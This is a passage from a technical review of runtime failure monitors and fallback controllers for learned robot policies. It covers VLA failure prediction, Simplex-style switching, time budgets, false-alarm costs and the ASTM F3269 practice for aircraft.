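VLA-Scope tries to predict failure after conditions have changed. It uses the first image and the instruction to decide whether the situation is unfamiliar and which of seven kinds of change is present. A second model then combines the kind of change with statistics of the robot's actions and a running average of activations. Training requires both successful and failed runs under changed conditions. Zhu and colleagues tested each task with a model trained on the other nine tasks.

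The AUROC rose from 0.69 after 10 actions to 0.85 after 60, in runs of up to 220 actions. At action 60, the risk score was above 0.5 in 71 per cent of runs that later failed and 13 per cent of those that succeeded. But by then it had passed 0.5 at least once in 51 per cent of the successful runs, so a robot that stopped the first time this happened would have interrupted about half of its successes. The first stage also failed to recognise 216 of the 1,400 changed situations, and in normal operation 45 runs that ended in failure would have received no risk score.

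All seven kinds of change were in the training data. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a monitor on a kind of change it had not been trained on. They trained it to recognise the steps just before a failure when a black rectangle covered part of the image. Its AUROC was 0.97 with the rectangle but 0.69 when the image shifted from side to side. Even the 0.97 is optimistic, because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions. With its threshold set on undisturbed runs, the monitor still gave an average of 3.3 warnings per undisturbed run.

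In the 2026 paper on sparse features, the best monitor for a real robot's two-cup task caught 8 of 14 failures, with one false alarm. It detected all six failures at the second cup but none of the four at the first, because those runs stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

Adding disturbed runs to the training and calibration data helps. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this with SAFE, using extra objects, clutter and reworded instructions. It rated the monitors by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real arm controlled by π0, F1 averaged over a range of thresholds rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed. For π0-FAST, the improved monitor scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for constant alarms.

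### Steady but wrong

A monitor that looks for erratic behaviour can work for one policy but miss failures in another that repeats the same mistake. FailureSpot's first training stage uses rough labels based on the assumption that failing robots produce inconsistent or unusually large movements. For π0, a monitor trained on these labels alone had an AUROC of 0.31 on new tasks, so it usually rated failed moments as healthier than normal ones. When π0 fails, it often repeats an unsuccessful grasp, and its plans stay consistent. The same labels gave an AUROC of 0.73 for π0-FAST, which more often swings its arm about when it fails.

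Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures with normal activations and consistent actions, such as when the robot stops confidently or ignores its instruction. A progress monitor can catch a robot that stops, because it falls behind schedule. A robot that puts the wrong object in the right place at the usual speed may still look on schedule. To catch this error, the monitor has to compare the outcome with the instruction, as a vision-language model could, but by then the robot has already moved the object.

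### Errors that reach both controller and monitor

A single sensor error can mislead both a learned policy and its monitor, as the stuck sensor did in the running example. If someone knocks a camera so that every object appears three centimetres too far left, the image is still sharp and ordinary, and its encoding may resemble those from training. The policy can then make a steady plan for a grasp that misses the object.

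FIPER uses the policy's image encoder, while Hide-and-Seek and Progress Probes use the policy's activations. An error in the encoding can therefore cause errors in both the policy and the monitor. ReAP has its own image network, so it may detect an encoding error, but it uses the same camera images. A sensor that the policy does not use, such as a force sensor in the gripper, would provide more independent evidence.

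Shared errors can also make a monitor's test results misleading. Suppose a policy fails in 10 per cent of runs and its monitor misses 20 per cent of the failures in tests. One would expect 2 per cent of runs to fail without an alarm. But if a camera fault causes half of the failures in use, and the monitor misses 80 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest, 5 per cent of runs will fail without an alarm.

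None of these results shows how a monitor's misses and false alarms change as sensor noise increases. VLA-Scope includes 200 runs with image noise, and its first stage flagged 89 per cent of them as unfamiliar, but Zhu and colleagues report failure-prediction accuracy for all seven kinds of change combined. Mahato and Ren tested each disturbance at only one strength.

*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) is a benchmark for robots whose surroundings change during a task. One experiment adds pixel noise with a standard deviation of 24 or 36, on a scale from 0 to 255, and covers part of the image. A small program estimates the noise in each image and triggers cleaning if the estimate reaches 12. The experiment compares the policy with no cleaning, constant cleaning and cleaning only when triggered. It does not test a range of noise levels near 12, where the program would be most likely to miss the noise.

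## What an alarm must trigger, and how quickly

An alarm can prevent a failure only if it arrives while some action can still save the plant. Balanced accuracy does not measure this, because an alarm raised after the robot has dropped the object still counts as correct.

### The time budget

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) defines the recoverable set as the states in which the backup controller can take over and keep the plant safe from then on. Detecting the fault, deciding what to do and handing over control must all finish before the plant leaves this set.

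In the running example, let N be 0.1 and suppose the sensor sticks at zero when x is 0.14, the largest offset of the healthy loop. The controller then commands zero, and x grows to 4.47 after 19 steps, where a command of −1 can still bring it back. After 20 steps x is 5.37, beyond the point of no return at 5, so the time budget is 19 steps.

The plant's residual does not reveal this fault, so we assume a second, accurate sensor raises the alarm and provides measurements to the fallback controller. A healthy first sensor never differs from the second by more than 0.1, so the first stuck reading, which is wrong by 0.14, triggers the alarm immediately. If the second sensor were as noisy as the first, detection could take five steps.

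That leaves at least 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds at ten steps a second, for the decision and the takeover. A rule that waits a second before acting, like ArduPilot's, would use most of that time, and an operator who needs two seconds to react would be too late.

A fallback that starts at the last moment also takes a long time to finish. From x = 4.47, the controller needs 13 steps, 11 of them at full power, to bring x back within 0.5. If x must never exceed 0.5, the budget is only six steps. A steady outward push of 0.1 on the plant cuts the original budget from 19 steps to 11, because it speeds up the growth and brings the point of no return closer.

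### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. A monitor watches the plant and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. This is a form of run-time assurance, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends as a complement to testing and verification, especially where a complete proof for a realistic learned system is infeasible. With Simplex, the proof has to cover only the simple controller, the monitor and the switch.

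The switching boundary has to lie inside the recoverable set, because the learned controller may do harm before the switch takes effect. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, switches if the plant could leave the safe region within two monitoring periods. One period may pass before the monitor checks again, and the second leaves time to act.

For the running example, suppose the learned controller can still issue d commands after a reading that raised no alarm, and each of them may push the plant outwards as hard as the actuator allows. Then x + 5 grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and the plant stays recoverable only if

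x < 10/1.2ᵈ − 5.

If the reading can be wrong by N, the threshold has to be lower by N. In the last column, the learned controller's commands are limited to 0.2 instead of 1.

| Commands before the fallback acts | Threshold, exact sensor | Threshold, N = 0.1 | Threshold, N = 0.1, commands up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.23 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.84 | 3.07 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 2.37 |
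| 4 | None | None | 1.79 |

A second step of delay lowers the threshold by 1.39, far more than the 0.1 from the noise. With four steps of delay, no threshold is safe, because a faulty controller could drive the plant from zero past the point of no return before the fallback acts. Limiting the commands restores a usable threshold, but the learned controller can then counter the drift only up to x = 1.

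Noise sometimes enters as more than a simple subtraction. *Robust Estimator-Based Safety Verification* (2019) tightens its safety boundary by the error of a state estimate. Without noise, the part of this margin due to the unknown starting state fades, but with noisy measurements the margin would settle at a non-zero value.

A monitor can recover some of the lost range by checking each proposed command before it reaches the actuator. In the running example, it would accept a command u if |1.2y + u| + 1.2N stays below 5. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues use this kind of prediction for a wheeled robot that must stay within a metre of its path (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). They calculate in advance which position and heading errors each of several simple controllers can correct on bends of different sharpness. The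 monitor looks up these errors for the bends ahead and lets the learned controller continue if at least one simple controller could recover from the predicted state. They report that this protected the robot from a controller trained by behaviour cloning, and that a check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst.

The simple controller must also cope with disturbances. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for this. Suppose the controller shrinks the distance to a safe trajectory at a rate γ, and the certified region extends to a distance r from that trajectory. At the region's edge, the controller reduces the distance at a speed of γr. If disturbances and model errors never increase the distance faster than that, the plant cannot leave the region.

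### Experiments with a fallback

*Aero-VPA* (2026) adds a shield of override rules to a learned drone policy. On one of its five missions, the shield raised successful flights from 7 to 20 out of 36. Over all five missions, it made the drone back off 0.9 times and nudged it 2.1 times per flight on average, and a barrier rule was active for 12.9 seconds. The shielded policy still completed only 94 of 180 flights, so frequent intervention does not ensure that the drone completes its mission.

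Interventions can occur in few time steps and still affect most runs. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tested a filter on learned cruise-control policies in simulation. The filter replaces unsafe commands with safe ones, and takes an emergency action if it finds none. One version took the emergency action in only 1,224 of 90,000 steps (1.4 per cent), but in 140 of 180 runs. No collisions occurred in these steps. In 812 of them, even the strongest braking command could not satisfy the safety limits. In 439 of those 812, the gap to the car ahead was already too small, so the emergency action came too late to meet the gap requirement.

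In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) paired neural controllers with simple ones on two physical machines. The first was a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. Its monitor computes an index that is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of a region from which the simple controller can recover. The monitor switches to the simple controller when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the neural one only when the index falls below 0.1, so that the two do not alternate rapidly. After a strong push, the pendulum was losing its balance under the neural controller, and the simple controller restored it.

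The second machine was a rover driving along a corridor. Its monitor limited the rover's speed near obstacles and stopped it when one was very close. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. Nesti and colleagues do not report how often either monitor intervened. On both machines, the monitor shared its position or distance sensors with the neural controller, so the tests do not show that the fallback would work if a sensor got stuck.

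Berrueta and colleagues tested a full-size racing car in the rain at up to 20 metres per second. An ordinary planner following an aggressive racing line stood in for a learned policy, but their method makes no assumption about how the main controller works. The monitor used forecasts five seconds ahead and allowed half a second for the takeover, in which the car can travel 10 metres. In one recovery, it switched 0.93 seconds before the car was forecast to cross the boundary. All eight recoveries in 30 minutes brought the car back to its conservative line. Nobody can tell how many were necessary, because the car never continued without a recovery after an alarm.

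### The ASTM practice for aircraft

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, current edition 2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, is mainly for unmanned aircraft with functions that normal certification cannot cover, including learned ones. ASTM presents the practice as an alternative to assuring such functions at design time.

The designer must define bounds that keep the aircraft safe and a tighter threshold that activates a recovery function. If the aircraft leaves the bounds, the assurance system has failed. The designer must also quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, including the time to select, start and switch to the recovery function. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function each need the level of assurance set by a safety assessment.

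The ASTM practice restricts the system to conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can handle it. Under this rule, the one-sensor running example has no coverage against a sensor stuck at zero. Its fallback could recover for 19 steps, but no monitor would trigger it. The practice also requires consistency checks on all incoming data. A range check alone would not catch the stuck sensor, since zero is a plausible reading.

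The practice only recommends that the designer choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent rapid switching back and forth. It leaves the acceptable rate to each aircraft's specification.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a robot performs 200 jobs a day and its policy would fail in 1 per cent of them. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of failures in time, with false alarms in 5 per cent of healthy runs, raises about 1.6 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones a day. If each alarm stops the robot until someone restarts it, as an alarm in the rover's closest obstacle zone does, most of the stops are needless. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small to avoid needless stops, since larger zones would often have stopped it in a two-metre-wide corridor.

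An operator who finds that six out of seven alarms are false may start to dismiss them. If the operator dismisses half of all alarms without checking, the monitor's useful detection rate falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Automatic takeover avoids this problem, but then every false alarm sets off the fallback.

That is dangerous if the fallback has risks of its own. Let f be the share of runs in which the policy would fail, D the share of these failures detected in time, α the false-alarm rate and r the probability that a fallback ends badly. The overall failure rate is then

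f(1 − D) + fDr + (1 − f)αr.

With the same figures and r = 10 per cent, the failure rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.78 per cent, and most of the remaining failures come from false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 7.3 per cent, the monitor no longer helps. At 15 per cent, which is common in tests of robot monitors, the monitor raises the failure rate to 1.8 per cent.

A 10 per cent risk is plausible. *SafeExplorer* (2026) uses learned recovery controllers to protect legged robots while they learn new behaviour. Recovery failed in 0.2 per cent of takeovers on the simulated Half-Cheetah, 8.7 per cent on the simulated Ant and at most 3 per cent on the four-legged Go1. The Ant's recovery controller controlled the robot for 27.6 per cent of the training steps, and the Ant had fallen 17,723 times while that controller was learning to recover.

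The choice of fallback can matter as much as the alarm. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), the unfiltered policy caused a hazard in 27 per cent of runs. Retreating whenever the filter triggered cut this by about 20 percentage points. Under all three triggering rules, two other fallbacks that modified the policy's command instead did markedly worse.

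The safety software can also cause needless fallbacks. In the cruise-control tests, 412 of the 1,224 emergency actions occurred because the program that searches for a safe command failed to return one, even though the gap to the car ahead was large enough in all of those steps.

Waiting longer before taking over can reduce needless takeovers, but it leaves less time to respond. An automatic system on US Air Force F-16s takes control from the pilot only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and gives it back once the flight path is clear. Pilots can therefore fly low on purpose, but the recovery manoeuvre has to work at short notice.

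### When nothing is safe to switch off

The rover can stop, and a satellite can often drift for a while without control. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes a learned attitude controller on the small satellite InnoCube. If the controller broke a limit, an independent monitor would have stopped it, left the satellite without commands, and later cut power to the wheels that turn the satellite. The monitor never had to intervene in the reported experiments, so they provide little evidence of how well the fallback works.

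A balanced pendulum, an unstable aircraft and the plant in the running example have no such passive safe state. Their fallback must keep controlling them, so it needs a sensor, an actuator, a computer and power that the original fault has not affected. Even a drone that responds to an alarm by landing needs active control until it reaches the ground.

If both sensors in the running example fail, the controller can still use its model for a short time. Suppose its last estimate of x is wrong by 0.1 and it commands whatever would bring that estimate to zero. With an exact model and no disturbances, the estimation error then grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, and the plant passes the point of no return after 22 steps. The model does not help if the actuator has failed.

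Keeping the plant close to its target adds little time, since halving the offset at failure gains only about four steps. A less unstable plant allows more time. If x grew by 10 per cent per step instead of 20, the point of no return would move from 5 to 10, and the time available after the sensor stuck at 0.14 would rise from 19 steps to 44.
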